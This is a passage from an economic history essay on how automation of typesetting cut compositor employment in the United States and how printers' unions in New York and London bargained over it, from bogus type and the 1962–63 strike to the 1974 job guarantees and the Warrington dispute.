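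### Before or after desktop publishing?

The table below shows the rates that these counts support. The rows cover different groups, so their rates cannot be multiplied together to give a total fall since 1950.

| Period | What was counted | Start and end | Annual change | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | Compositors in the labour force | 179,000 to 183,000 | +0.2% | None |
| 1960–70 | Compositors in the labour force | 193,000 to 163,000 | −1.7% | 41 years |
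| 1972–80 | Employed compositors | Fell by less than 60,000 | Slower than about −5.6% | More than 12 years |
| 1987 to about 2008 | All employees of specialist prepress firms | 70,000 to 25,000 | About −4.7% | 14 to 15 years |
| 2006–25 | Prepress technicians' jobs | 71,000 to 24,700 | −5.4% | 12 years |
| 2025–35, projected | Prepress technicians' jobs | 24,700 to 20,900 | −1.7% | 41 years |

The figure for the 1970s is only a limit. Leon lists the ten occupations that lost 60,000 workers or more between 1972 and 1980, and compositors are not among them. If there were about 163,000 at the start, as in the 1970 census, a loss of just under 60,000 in eight years works out at 5.6 per cent a year. The real rate could have been much lower. (Leon left out occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers in 1980, but compositors would have had to lose more than two thirds of their number to drop out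 that way.)

The figures for specialist prepress firms come from an undated column on the printing-trade website WhatTheyThink, apparently written in about 2008. These firms included typesetters, colour separators and platemakers that worked for printers and publishers. The figures count all their employees, including clerks and managers, but exclude compositors at newspapers and in printers' own departments.

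Prepress employment as a whole fell by an average of between 1.5 and 2.9 per cent a year from 1970, the year of the last census figure, to 2006. In 1970 there were 203,000 compositors, photoengravers, lithographers, stereotypers and electrotypers. The comparable group had 71,000 jobs in 2006, or 119,000 with job printers included. The range is rough because the 1970 figure counts people while the 2006 figures count jobs, and nobody knows how the 1970 census takers would have classified each job printer. Even its upper end is well below the 5.4 per cent annual decline of the following two decades.

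The steepest percentage decline probably came after desktop publishing arrived. The evidence for this is stronger for prepress work in general than for typesetting alone, because Leon's limit could hide a sharp fall in the late 1970s. At large newspapers, however, direct input had removed the main typing job before the Macintosh went on sale.

The answer also depends on whether one counts workers or percentages. The United States lost about 3,000 compositors a year in the 1960s and about 2,400 prepress technicians a year between 2006 and 2025, but the later percentage rate was three times as high because so few workers were left. The percentage describes workers' chances of keeping a job, but the number of people may matter more to an employment office or a union pension fund.

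Official forecasters underestimated how fast the work would disappear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1979) expected "very little growth" in the printing crafts between 1976 and 1985, though one of them had already shrunk by a sixth in the 1960s. The Handbook later projected that the number of prepress technicians would fall from 71,000 in 2006 to 56,000 in 2016, or 2.3 per cent a year. At that pace there would still have been 45,000 in 2025, nearly twice the actual number. The current projection, a fall of 1.7 per cent a year, would be a sudden slowdown, and the Bureau's record with this occupation is a reason to doubt it.

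### One night or several decades

Anyone who measured the speed of change by the last night of hot metal at *The New York Times* would call it instantaneous.

The change took the company years, from the 1974 contract to the end of paste-up. The printers' employment changed more slowly than their tasks because the contract protected their jobs.

National employment fell more slowly still, because employers converted at different times. If every newspaper and printer had dismissed all its compositors in a single night, but those nights had been spread evenly over 25 years, national employment would have fallen by only 4 per cent of its original level each year. About half the compositors would still have been at work after twelve years. Conversion dates did vary widely, and the richest papers did not always convert first, because union contracts delayed some of them.

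The printing industry as a whole grew while desktop publishing was taking work from typesetting firms. According to WhatTheyThink, employment in commercial printing rose by nearly 40 per cent, from fewer than 600,000 people in about 1987 to a peak of almost 830,000 in mid-1998. A study of total printing employment that ended in 1998 would therefore have found no sign of displacement. Cheaper typesetting may have helped the rest of the industry, since customers could spend the savings on printing more brochures.

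### Technology or falling demand?

The printing industry kept adding workers until 1998, so a lack of demand for print can't explain why prepress firms were losing them before then. The Handbook attributes these losses to the spread of desktop publishing software, which it says had eliminated most of the typesetting and composition jobs tied to older methods.

A general decline in factory work does not explain much either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2006) recoded later censuses to match the 1950 categories and found that the number of production craftsmen of all kinds fell from 3.4 million in 1970 to 2.5 million in 2000, or about 1 per cent a year.

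Newspapers began to lose readers before commercial printers began to lose customers. The Oregon Employment Department's *Technology Reduces Employment in the Printing Industry* cites trade figures showing that paid circulation started to drop in the late 1980s. Weekday circulation fell from 62.3 million in 1990 to 40.4 million in 2014, or 1.8 per cent a year. But circulation is a poor guide to the demand for compositors, because a page takes the same labour to set whether the newspaper prints 10,000 copies or a million. Falling circulation first reduces work in the pressroom and in delivery. It reduces work in the composing room only when the publisher prints fewer pages or closes the paper.

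Both causes reduced employment after 2000. Printing lost about 300,000 employees, or a little over 37 per cent, between December 2000 and 2009, according to a later WhatTheyThink article that used Bureau of Labor Statistics data. Firms that specialised in prepress or in finishing work such as binding lost more than 50 per cent. Roughly three quarters of their losses were therefore in line with the decline of printing in general, and the rest were specific to these firms.

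In *Printing*, a government guide to the industry, the Bureau forecast that total employment in printing would fall by 21.8 per cent between 2006 and 2016, and employment of prepress technicians by 28.7 per cent. On those figures, the industry's decline would again account for about three quarters of the fall in prepress employment.

At most three quarters can be blamed on falling demand, and the true share must be lower. Printing companies also shed workers because presses became faster and more automatic, and because some customers bought their printing abroad. WhatTheyThink notes that some specialist prepress businesses became digital printers or design studios, so their employees left this category without necessarily losing their jobs. The period also ends in a deep recession, when printers had other reasons to cut staff.

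People in the industry disagree about why jobs have been lost since then. Printing Impressions' *Bureau of Labor Statistics Decision to Stop Tracking Printing Industry* quotes an industry representative who attributed the loss of 44,000 jobs between 2010 and 2018, almost 10 per cent, to higher productivity rather than weaker demand. The Valley News blames both, saying that Americans send fewer cards and hand out fewer brochures while printing technology has improved. That loss averages only about 1.3 per cent a year. Prepress technician jobs disappeared about four times as fast on average between 2006 and 2025, although that period also includes the recession. Software was probably still removing prepress work long after most designers had started to send in finished files.

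Even the industry figures are now harder to follow, because the Bureau stopped publishing its detailed series on commercial printing. The industry had become too small, with so few firms left in a category that a reader might work out one company's confidential figures from the total.

### How much could attrition absorb?

Employment can fall without employers dismissing anyone. Some compositors retired, died or found other jobs every year, and an employer could shrink the composing room by not replacing them. How fast this process, called attrition, can reduce a workforce depends mainly on how old the workers are and how often they leave.

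A hypothetical workforce of 1,000 compositors has the same number of people at every age from 20 to 64. Everyone who stays retires at 65, and no apprentices join. About 22 people, or 2.2 per cent of the original workforce, retire each year. After ten years, retirement alone has reduced the workforce by 222, to 778.

Others leave before they reach 65. Suppose that a fixed share q of the remaining workers dies, falls ill or changes occupation each year. The number left after t years is then

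N(t) = 1,000 × (1 − t/45) × (1 − q)^t

If q is 1 per cent, 703 compositors are left after ten years, an average decline of 3.5 per cent a year. If q is 3 per cent, 574 are left, an average decline of 5.4 per cent a year.

An older workforce shrinks faster. The table shows the average annual decline over ten years for three age profiles, assuming workers are spread evenly within the 50–64 age group.

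| Share of workers aged 50 to 64 | Nobody leaves before 65 | 1% a year leave early | 3% a year leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 1.4% | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| One third (equal numbers at every age) | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| One half | 4.0% | 4.9% | 6.9% |

The projected rate for American craft workers falls within this range. In its 1979 report, the Bureau projected that deaths, retirements and other departures from the labour force would create 3.1 million openings in the crafts between 1976 and 1985. With craft employment forecast to rise from 11.3 to 13.7 million, about 2.8 per cent of craft workers would leave each year.

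That figure leaves out people who moved to another occupation. Between 1965 and 1970, about a third of all American workers changed occupation, creating three openings for every two that came from deaths and departures from the labour force. If that ratio had held for craft workers, total departures from their occupations would have been about 7 per cent a year. Compositors almost certainly moved less, because they had spent six years learning a trade that paid unusually well, and few of their skills were worth as much elsewhere. For a trade of mixed ages, a reasonable guess is 3 to 5 per cent a year.

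The decline of the 1960s, at 1.7 per cent a year, was well within that limit. The trade as a whole could shrink at that rate without any dismissals. If 3.5 per cent of compositors left each year, employers could have replaced about half of them. The later declines, of 4.7 to 5.4 per cent a year, were possible without layoffs only if the workforce was old or many people left early. Specialist prepress and finishing firms lost more than half their jobs between 2000 and 2009, which is at least 7.4 per cent a year, faster than any case in the table. Some of those workers must have been laid off, or moved when their firm changed its business.

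Stopping recruitment also raises the attrition rate, because the workforce gets older. In the example with equal numbers at every age, 2.2 per cent of the workers retire in the first year. Ten years later the youngest is 30, and 2.9 per cent of those who remain retire each year. Stopping recruitment also keeps young people out of the trade. They are harmed by the change too, although no count of displaced compositors includes them.

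These national averages are little help to a single newspaper that has just installed new equipment. If it employs 1,000 compositors and suddenly needs only 500, attrition takes 18 years to remove the surplus, assuming equal numbers at every age and 1 per cent leaving early each year. Even if half the workers are over 50, it takes 13 years.

In the 18-year case, the newspaper would pay for about 4,300 years of work it did not need, or eight and a half years' wages for each surplus job. Ignoring interest and future pay rises, it would save money by offering 500 compositors anything less than that amount each to leave at once. Publishers therefore had good reason to pay large sums to surplus printers whose contracts protected them from dismissal.

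## What did American printers' unions bargain for, and what did they get?

The best terms American compositors won were jobs until retirement, in return for letting publishers automate as they pleased. New York's newspapers and compositors agreed to this exchange in 1974, though they were already bargaining over substitutes for the Linotype in 1948.

### Claiming the machine, then pricing it

The International Typographical Union (ITU) tried to claim the work on each new machine for printers, as it had with the Linotype. Its New York branch, Local 6 or "Big Six", was in a strong position to insist on this because even the foremen in the city's newspaper composing rooms belonged to the union (Freeman, 2000, *Working-Class New York*). A compositor with a regular job, or "situation", could hire a substitute whenever he liked. Kerth (2024), in *Recalling the ITU*, a memoir of working as a printer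 in several cities from 1962, recalls that the chapel's elected chairman, not the employer, hired new workers.

Publishers were looking for ways round this control soon after the Second World War. TIME's *The Press* describes a night in the late 1940s when *The New York Times* produced a few hundred copies of a 48-page edition without printers. Typists set it on Vari-Typers, office machines that could produce columns ready for the camera. The paper was spending about $20,000 a week, with 350 typists and other extra staff, to rehearse for a possible strike by the compositors.

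In 1948 Local 6 demanded jurisdiction, the exclusive right to do the work, over Vari-Typers and phototypesetting machines. According to *Adapt or Resist?* (Parker, 2022), a study of how unions responded to automation, the union settled for a promise that publishers would use substitute processes only during a strike, and the two sides renewed it in 1950 and 1953. While those contracts ran, newspapers elsewhere had about 3,000 Teletypesetter units, which drove Linotypes from punched tape, but New York's daily composing rooms had none. In March 1955 the publishers conceded jurisdiction over both tape and phototypesetting (Parker, 2022).

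The union then set terms that made the machines hardly worth buying. Under rules agreed in 1961, a newspaper that wanted tape operators had to train twice as many as it needed. The course lasted 70 weeks and cost $2,000 a student, and trainees received full union wages. If they did no other work, the paper would have paid nearly three years' wages for each operator it wanted. Fully trained printers also had to watch the tape-driven Linotypes, and each could watch no more than three machines. By 1962 only newspapers that printed editions outside New York had found tape worthwhile, because the same tape could serve every edition.

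With the Linotype, locals had accepted low learners' wages to make retraining affordable. Local 6 now did almost the reverse.

Elsewhere the union put more effort into teaching its members the new processes, and in 1962 it opened a training centre in Colorado Springs. Retraining could help a compositor keep a job only if he wanted to learn and there was still work for him in the new process. At the *Oakland Tribune*, according to Kerth, Linotype operators refused to move to the tape keyboards, so the company won a contract clause that let it hire outsiders as trainees. Kerth was one of them, and the union admitted her at full pay once she was fast enough. The keyboard work therefore stayed with the ITU, while the Linotype operators gradually moved to page makeup, other departments or small commercial shops.

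The ITU backed these demands with the threat of a strike. It took part in 335 strikes and lockouts between 1945 and 1961, according to Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012). It could sustain long strikes because members all over the country paid into a common fund.

### Setting type for the melting pot

The union's best-known rule concerned "bogus", type that compositors set only to throw away. Around 1900, advertisers began sending newspapers moulds from which a stereotyper could cast a finished advertisement, so nobody had to set the type. The ITU responded with contracts that required its members to set the advertisement anyway. According to TIME, they set the duplicate, proofread it, corrected it and assembled it as if for printing, then melted it down.

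Congress tried to curb such practices in 1947 by banning "featherbedding", which it defined as making an employer pay for services that nobody performed. Newspaper publishers argued that the ban covered bogus. In *American Newspaper Pub. Assn. v. Labor Board* (1953) the US Supreme Court disagreed, because the printers actually set the type and the employers had consented to it. The Court left unions and employers to bargain over whether the work was worth paying for. Under its reasoning, printers were on safer legal ground if they did useless work than if they were paid without working. Justice Douglas, dissenting, could not see how type "set up only to be thrown away" was a service to the newspaper.

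By 1962 this right to reset outside material, which also covered stock-market tables, cost New York's publishers $1.2 million a year. The sum mattered less than the principle that employers could accept a labour-saving product but had to pay for the labour it saved.

### The 114-day strike

In the early 1960s the publishers wanted to set financial tables from punched tape supplied by the news agencies, so that their own composing rooms would not have to type them. Bertram Powers, who became president of Local 6 in 1961, wanted higher pay, a 35-hour week, and the same expiry date for all the newspaper unions' contracts. The Newspaper Guild, which represented reporters and office staff, had been settling first, and Powers resented having to follow terms won by a weaker union.

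At two in the morning on 8 December 1962, Powers called a strike at four papers he considered financially sound. The publishers of four others locked out their staff in support of the struck papers. About 17,000 people stopped work. ITU members across the country voted by 62,913 to 21,869 to give 3 per cent of their earnings to the strike fund, which ended the publishers' hope that it would run out. The *New York Post* resumed publication on its own on 4 March. The other papers stayed shut until the end of the month.

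Local 6 got its common expiry date and a small cut in hours. Its members gained $12.63 a week. The publishers had offered $9.20, and Powers was still demanding $38 when the strike began. The pay settlement was therefore only about an eighth of the way from the publishers' offer to the union's demand.

The contract let the publishers use outside tape for about two thirds of the material they had wanted to set with it. They promised not to lay anybody off because of the tape and to share the savings, though the contract did not set the amount. Compositors first rejected these terms by 1,621 votes to 1,557, then accepted them by 2,562 to 1,763 after the ITU's national leaders and the other New York unions withdrew their support for the strike.

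### A veto on computers

Powers won much more in 1965 without a full strike. He threatened one and used a series of "chapel meetings", which compositors held in the composing room during working hours, stopping production until the meetings ended. The publishers agreed not to install automated equipment without the approval of both Local 6 and the ITU. They also agreed to pay all direct savings from outside tape into a union automation fund, so a newspaper might still use the tape for speed but not to save money.

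The *Post* had spent weeks trying to install a typesetting computer, but the union wanted half of the wage savings in return for its approval. According to TIME's *Unions*, the publisher, Dorothy Schiff, called this "enormous tribute" and gave up the computer. The newspaper would have had to pay for the machine out of its own half of the savings. If a computer cost $100,000 a year and saved $150,000 in wages, for example, the publisher would gain $50,000 by keeping all the savings but lose $25,000 if it gave the union $75,000. A computer therefore had to save twice its cost to break even, at a time when many early systems barely paid for themselves.

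The Guild struck the *Times* later in 1965, partly to win the same veto. After 25 days it won protection for its members' jobs and jurisdiction, but not a general right to block machines. The compositors had their veto because they could stop the paper, and the ITU's president often pointed out that the Guild could not do that by itself.

Local 6 kept its veto in the agreements of 1967 and 1970, again with the help of chapel meetings. The meetings took up 15 hours of each working day at the *Daily News* in 1967 and 17 hours at the *Times* in 1970. By then, newspapers in other cities were converting to phototypesetting. In September 1973 Powers disguised himself as an apprentice, slipped into a trade show in Manhattan and asked a salesman whether a new phototypesetter was worthwhile. *Vanity Fair* reports that the salesman said it was worthwhile enough to make union printers irrelevant.

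### The 1974 contract

Events at the *Daily News* proved him right the following spring. The paper had installed phototypesetting machines and staffed them with people from outside the ITU. After the compositors had slowed their work for 19 days, managers began to set the paper on the new machines. Powers smashed a printing plate made with the new equipment, and the police arrested him for trespass. His members walked out, but the other unions crossed their picket line and the *News* kept printing, at up to two million copies a day. The *News* printer Helen Zalph recalls in a 1981 interview, History Matters' *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*, that some members of other unions did the compositors' work.

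The dispute lasted a little over two weeks. In 1962 the compositors had shut the city's papers for almost four months, but this time they could not shut even one, and Powers settled. The agreement with the *News* and the *Times*, dated 29 July 1974, ran for eleven years.

| What the compositors received | What the publishers received |
|---|---|
| Jobs for life for 1,785 regular workers and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the *Times* | Unlimited freedom to automate |
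| A guarantee that would continue even if nobody signed another contract | The right to leave jobs unfilled when people left |
| Six months' paid "productivity leave" for each worker | Freedom to ignore seniority in assigning and retraining people |
| Better pensions and a bonus for early retirement | An end to longstanding work rules |

Accounts of the bonus differ: Freeman gives $2,500, while Parker says it could reach $15,000.

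TIME reported that an elderly printer sang "After You've Gone" at the meeting to vote on the contract. Members approved the contract almost unanimously, a striking change from how they had voted on earlier proposals to allow automation.

| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961, first vote | Some tape and phototypesetting | 317 | 474 | 40% |
| 1961, second vote | The same | 3,798 | 3,548 | 52% |
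| 1963, first vote | Limited use of outside tape | 1,557 | 1,621 | 49% |
| 1963, second vote | The same | 2,562 | 1,763 | 59% |
| 1965 | Veto on automation | 442 | 28 | 94% |
| 1970 | Veto kept | 293 | 8 | 97% |
| 1974 | Unlimited automation with jobs for life | 1,009 | 41 | 96% |

Parker concludes that members were trying to protect their own employment rather than the union, since they accepted automation once their jobs were safe. The votes are consistent with this but do not prove it. Members at first rejected the 1963 contract, even though it banned layoffs caused by tape. The 1974 guarantee was much broader and had no end date, but the members voting on it had also just seen a newspaper published without them, and some may have feared that the next offer would be worse.

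The publishers' reasons for paying so much after winning the fight at the *News* are less clear. They may have doubted that they could keep printing through a long dispute, and the *Times* had not shown that it could print through one at all. The guarantee was also getting cheaper every year. Most of the printers who walked out of the *Times* in 1962 were in their forties, so those still there in 1974 were mostly in their fifties.

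The *Times* had already lost many compositors before it could automate freely. Bolshevik Tendency's *The Decline of the Printers Union* (2020), a left-wing critique that dates from about 1988, says the paper employed 1,200 union printers in 1960. If the counts are comparable, about a third of those jobs had gone by 1974.

### Washington: a guarantee and a series of buyouts

In the same year, compositors at the *Washington Post* signed their first contract with a lifetime guarantee. Some sections of the paper were already being produced without hot metal, and the six-year agreement let the company phase in computers. APWU's *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003), an article in a postal union's magazine, gives approximate numbers.

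| Date | Printers at the *Post* | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1974, before the contract | 1,000, sharing some 700 situations | Publisher offers guarantees and a buyout |
| After the first buyout | 800 | About a fifth of the situation-holders leave |
| October 1980 | 500 | Last Linotype page; everybody left now does paste-up |
| Soon after late 2000 | None | The last printers accept severance |

The company repeated its buyout offer every two or three years between 1974 and 1980, and afterwards. As a result, half the printers had left by the time the last Linotype stopped.

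Such guarantees remained valuable for decades. After a strike at Detroit's newspapers that ended in 1997, about 90 workers there still had jobs for life, according to CWA, the communications union that had absorbed the ITU. The publishers offered each of them $70,000 and several years of free health care to retire.

A guarantee did not make a composing room shrink slowly. The rates below use the same formula as the national figures.

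| Newspaper | Change in number of printers | Annual decline |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 1960–74 | 1,200 to 810 | 2.8% |
| *New York Times*, 1974 to about 1988 | 810 to about 300 | 6.8% |
| *Daily News*, 1974–81 | Fell by half | At least 9% |
| *Washington Post*, 1974–80 | 1,000 to 500 | 11% |

The *Daily News* figure comes from Zalph's recollection that half the printers remained, doing almost double the work. The other numbers are also round, but they clearly show that all three composing rooms shrank faster after 1974 than prepress employment did nationally from 2006 to 2025, even though the newspapers had promised not to dismiss these workers. The composing rooms at the *News* and the *Post* also shrank faster than ordinary attrition could easily explain, even in an ageing workforce. At the *Post*, buyouts made up much of the difference.

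### Did the 1962–63 strike kill New York's newspapers?

Tom Wolfe, a reporter at the *Herald Tribune* during the strike, told Vanity Fair that stubborn union leaders had managed "to kill off four newspapers out of seven". Four of the city's seven big dailies did disappear within about four years of the strike, and the smaller *Long Island Star-Journal* followed soon afterwards.

| Newspaper | Role in the dispute | What happened next | Time since the strike |
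|---|---|---|---|
| *Daily Mirror* | Locked out its staff | Closed in October 1963 | Six months |
| *Herald Tribune* | Locked out its staff | Joined the *World Journal Tribune*, which closed in May 1967 | Three years to the merger, four to the closure |
| *Journal-American* | Struck | The same | The same |
| *World-Telegram & Sun* | Struck | The same | The same |
| *Long Island Star-Journal* | Locked out its staff | Closed after a strike in March 1968 | Five years |
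| *Times* and *Daily News* | Struck | Survived | |
| *Post* | Locked out its staff | Survived | |

The strike clearly damaged the newspapers. When the *Herald Tribune* came back, its daily circulation was down by 92,000 and its annual payroll was up by $1.26 million. Both it and the *Times* doubled their price to ten cents. Circulation also dropped at the *Journal-American* and the *World-Telegram*, and many readers had got used to television news. The *Mirror* closed so soon afterwards that the strike very probably affected the timing, and according to TIME's *Newspapers* (1965), the strike hastened the closure.

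But New York had been losing newspapers for decades, going from 19 dailies in the 1920s to seven major ones by 1962. The *Mirror* was already losing money, and Powers had spared the papers he thought were struggling because he did not want to be blamed for putting them out of business. Advertisers were moving to television and readers to the suburbs. San Francisco went from five dailies to two without a strike like New York's.

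The three papers that merged planned to launch the *World Journal Tribune* on 25 April 1966 with far fewer staff. According to 6sqft's *How two 1960s strikes shaped NYC's newspaper culture forever*, the ten newspaper unions said about 35 per cent of their 5,700 members there would lose their jobs. The unions struck, delaying the launch by four and a half months, until September. AP's *Pressmen Ratify Pact at New York's Struck World Journal Tribune* (1966) reports that the pressmen accepted terms in late August by only 263 votes to 208. The merged paper then lasted eight months. The 1966 strike was a more immediate problem for it than the strike that had ended three years earlier.

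Resistance to automation probably explains little of this. The extra payroll at the *Herald Tribune* alone was slightly more than all the publishers together had been spending on bogus. Even large savings on typesetting would not have brought back readers or advertisers.

The closure of the *Star-Journal* is the one that can best be blamed on the union's stand on automation. Management said in 1967 that the paper would go out of business unless it could cut costs by automating. Local 6 refused and went on strike, and the paper closed for good. Publishers often make such threats in negotiations, but this one was genuine. The 1962–63 strike brought some closures forward, but the papers it weakened were already in trouble.

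### A good price, or a closed door?

Freeman calls it a "magnificent accomplishment" that a generation of printers lived out their lives in security while their occupation nearly vanished, but he adds that New York's unions generally failed to save jobs for later generations. Bolshevik Tendency argues that the "deadly attrition clauses" guaranteed only that the union would keep shrinking, and blames leaders who preferred compromise to a fight.

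The contract was a very good bargain for the compositors who signed it. They got an income for life in return for a veto that had lost most of its force once the *Daily News* could print without them. Zalph called the deal "kind of a miracle". Fighting on, as the union's critics might have preferred, looks risky in hindsight, because strikes by newspaper craft unions tended to go badly after 1974. The *Washington Post* replaced its striking pressmen in 1975, and the ITU lost a strike at the *Chicago Tribune* in 1985.

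The objection about successors is weaker than it looks, because a newspaper that no longer needed its existing compositors was not going to need apprentices. The contract closed the trade to young people sooner and in a more orderly way, but they would have found few jobs in it anyway. They also avoided spending six years learning a trade that was about to disappear.

The guarantee protected only a minority of Local 6. At least 7,774 members had voted on the strike fund in 1961, more than four times the 1,785 who received guarantees at the *Times* and the *News*. The local also had contracts with about 600 commercial printing shops, whose compositors gained nothing from the guarantee. The guarantee also deprived other newspaper unions of an ally that could once have stopped production. Freeman notes that the *News* and the *Post* could attack their unions so fiercely two decades later partly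 because automation let managers publish through a strike.

Neuschatz (2017), in *As the Ink Fades*, an interview with a former typesetter and union organiser, puts some of the blame on the ITU's reluctance to change as nimbly as employers did. But it is hard to see what change would have been enough while the ITU remained a union of compositors. Parker's theory suggests that joining with other occupations might have helped. When a craft is automated, a union for that craft alone suffers all the losses, while a union that covers many occupations also represents people who benefit. If compositors and reporters had belonged to one union, typesetting could have moved into the newsroom without leaving the union's jurisdiction. But the Guild feared that the much larger ITU would absorb it, and members of the two unions often crossed each other's picket lines. The unions ended nearly four years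 of merger talks in 1981 without agreement.

### Beyond the contract

New York's compositors slowed computerisation in their own city. The *New York Times* first aimed to computerise its typesetting in 1964 and finished leaving hot metal in 1978. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019) argues that these compositors set the pace of change for the whole country, but many newspapers elsewhere did not wait for New York. The non-union *Los Angeles Times* installed computers while New York's publishers were still arguing about tape.

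Even with a contract in force, unions found their jurisdiction hard to defend. Zalph remembered that compositors used to chase other people off the floor for touching a piece of hot metal. By 1981 reporters had their own terminals. They were not supposed to proofread and correct type, but a printer could not see whether somebody in another room had called up a story and changed a word.

Desktop publishing put typesetting almost entirely out of the union's reach. A jurisdiction clause bound only employers who had signed a contract with compositors, and an advertising agency that bought a Macintosh had not signed one. The agency had no composing room to picket, and it dismissed no one when its designers began to set their own type. Kerth thought the union had adapted as well as it could. She and her colleagues had moved from tape keyboards to electric typewriters and then to computers, but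 after desktop publishing "there was simply no work left for composing rooms".

By then the ITU was already failing. It had 103,000 active members in 1960, and most counts put its peak at around 120,000 later that decade. By 1986 it had about 45,000, a decline of 3.1 per cent a year from 1960. Some counts included retired members and others did not, so the figures are not perfectly comparable. They also include mailers, who prepared newspapers for delivery, so they are not an exact count of compositors.

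With fewer people paying dues, the union's leaders looked for a merger that would keep it solvent. In 1985 members voted two to one against merging with the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, because they feared losing their independence. They later joined the Communications Workers of America, and the ITU ceased to exist on 31 December 1986, less than two years after Apple announced the LaserWriter.

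## Why did Britain's transition end in mass dismissal when other countries negotiated?

London's newspaper printers never won a job guarantee like New York's, though their unions had been at least as powerful. Union leaders agreed a national plan for new technology with the publishers in 1976, but the members rejected it. In January 1986, Rupert Murdoch's company News International dismissed about 6,000 workers at once and moved its four national papers to a new plant at Wapping, in east London, where it could print without them.

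### How the chapels ran Fleet Street

"Fleet Street" meant Britain's national newspapers, most of which had offices in or near that London street. Their union chapels did much of what a personnel department did elsewhere. In *The Ghosts of Fleet Street*, Priemel (2025) counts more than 400 chapels in 1961, including 46 at the Mirror Group alone. Because of the closed shop, a newspaper that needed extra workers had to ask the union branch to send them. Each chapel negotiated how many people a job required, how long they worked and what they earned on top of the basic rate, and some took home nearly three times that rate.

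The chapels also disciplined their members. At the *News of the World*, chapel inspectors caught pressroom workers slipping out for a pint during unofficial breaks, and the chapel punished them.

Sixteen unions had members in British printing in the late 1950s, and they closely guarded the boundaries between their members' jobs. In 1960 the *Daily Mirror* needed a special agreement about who could carry waste paper away from the presses. Members of one union put the paper on a table, members of a second inspected it, and members of a third tied it up.

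"Ghost money" came from staffing agreements. If an agreement called for 20 workers on a shift and only 16 came, the employer still paid 20 wages, and the 16 shared the other four, which raised their pay by a quarter. Some agreements even covered machines that did not exist. The *Daily Express* had no room for the extra presses that both sides wanted, but it paid for work on them anyway.

Ghost money went mostly to the less skilled workers in the pressroom and the warehouse, who used it to make up for lower wages. Compositors on piecework charged for advertisements that an agency had already set, much as American printers did. When *The Times* introduced punched tape in the early 1950s, its compositors demanded two hours' overtime a week as compensation.

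### Waste, or a share of the takings?

Critics of these practices had good evidence of waste. The Mirror Group studied its own publications in the early 1960s and found that staffing on comparable titles differed by as much as 40 per cent, a gap that differences in the work can hardly explain. Some of the more famous evidence is weaker. Employers told a Royal Commission that a cutting machine in Watford had a crew of eleven where Americans would use three, but nobody produced proof. Printers were also said to have signed for a second wage as Mickey Mouse, but the false name varies between accounts.

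Union officials openly admitted to the practices and called them part of the price of labour. Employers had signed the agreements and could give notice to end them. They also benefited from the arrangement, because the unions found extra workers at short notice and the chapels kept order. An official inquiry in the 1960s concluded that the industry had too few managers to do these jobs itself. When a new machine raised output, officials wanted their members to share the gain. One asked the Royal Commission why working people should "be thrown into the gutter" because of new machinery. Priemel argues that the quarrel was really about who had the right to decide what counted as work.

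Both sides had a point, but about different practices. Ghost money transferred income from owners to workers without wasting anybody's time, whereas keeping an unneeded worker beside a press wasted that worker's time. The *Financial Times* reputedly paid some of the highest wages in the industry and still made a steady profit, which fits the idea that the unions took a share of existing profits.

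By the 1970s many papers had little profit left to share. According to *Technological Change in the National Press* (1978), the quality dailies made a combined profit of £380,000 between 1970 and 1975, or less than £80,000 a year.

Ghost money also made new technology harder to negotiate, because workers could earn more when a job was left unfilled. Removing the four ghosts from that shift of 20 would put nobody out of work, but it would cut the pay of the other 16 by a fifth. The Mirror Group had discovered this when it tried to replace casual shifts with permanent jobs. Its chairman, Cecil King, told the Royal Commission, "The idea of these ghost men turning into real men was not popular."

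### The plan that members rejected

Publishers became seriously interested in computerised typesetting in 1975, when their finances were getting worse and American newspapers were showing what it could do. Printers had noticed too, and in January of that year the *Daily Mirror* lost 1.3 million copies to disputes. The trade paper *Press Gazette*, quoted in a later look back at its coverage by the journalist Jon Slattery, attributed the disputes to "the perceptive and accurate fear" that Fleet Street's jobs would evaporate.

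Managements and union leaders set up a joint committee to negotiate terms for the new technology. On 12 October 1976 it announced that it had agreed on its recommendations, and the Trade Secretary told the House of Commons that talks at individual newspapers would follow if both sides adopted them (Hansard, 1976). The resulting plan, *Programme for Action*, offered voluntary redundancy, better pensions, retraining and no compulsory redundancies in return for accepting the technology. Union members voted it down in 1977.

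New York's compositors had accepted a similar exchange three years earlier, but they had a firmer promise and had just seen the *Daily News* printed without them. London's printers had no such experience and were used to winning. Priemel notes that union leaders struggled to convince them that their bargaining power was shrinking.

### *The Times* closes for nearly a year

The Thomson Organisation, which owned *The Times* and *The Sunday Times*, then tried to force the issue. A speaker in a Commons debate in May 1978 said that large conglomerates had bought most of the national papers, so their boards worried less about the cost of resisting a strike (Hansard, 1978). Thomson was one of these conglomerates and had a large income from North Sea oil.

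Thomson gave its unions until the end of November 1978 to accept uninterrupted production, lower staffing and new technology, including direct input by journalists. When some refused, it stopped publishing both papers. Priemel calls the stoppage a strike, but management imposed it. In April 1979 the company tried to print an overseas edition of *The Times* in Frankfurt but gave up after one small run because of protests outside the plant.

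The papers returned in November 1979, after the closure had cost Thomson about £40 million. The company got its computers, but the NGA, the compositors' union, kept the typesetting keyboards for its own members, so compositors went on retyping what journalists had already typed. Thomson could afford a year without newspapers, but it had no other workforce or plant to produce them. In 1981 it sold both titles to Murdoch.

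### Warrington and the new laws

Eddie Shah, who published free local papers in north-west England, could print somewhere else. In 1983 the NGA called a strike at his Stockport works because he employed non-members at another site. Six of its members walked out and Shah dismissed them. He kept printing at Warrington, and one night that November several thousand pickets tried to stop the papers leaving the plant. Police in riot gear cleared the road.

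The union might have won a few years earlier, but Margaret Thatcher's government had since changed the law. The Employment Act 1980 limited lawful picketing to a worker's own workplace. The Employment Act 1982 let employers sue unions as well as their officials, and narrowed the kinds of dispute in which unions had legal protection. Courts fined the NGA £675,000 in total and ordered the seizure of its assets. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions, refused to back further unlawful action, and the NGA gave up in January 1984. Later that year, another Act removed unions' legal protection for strikes called without a secret ballot.

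### Wapping

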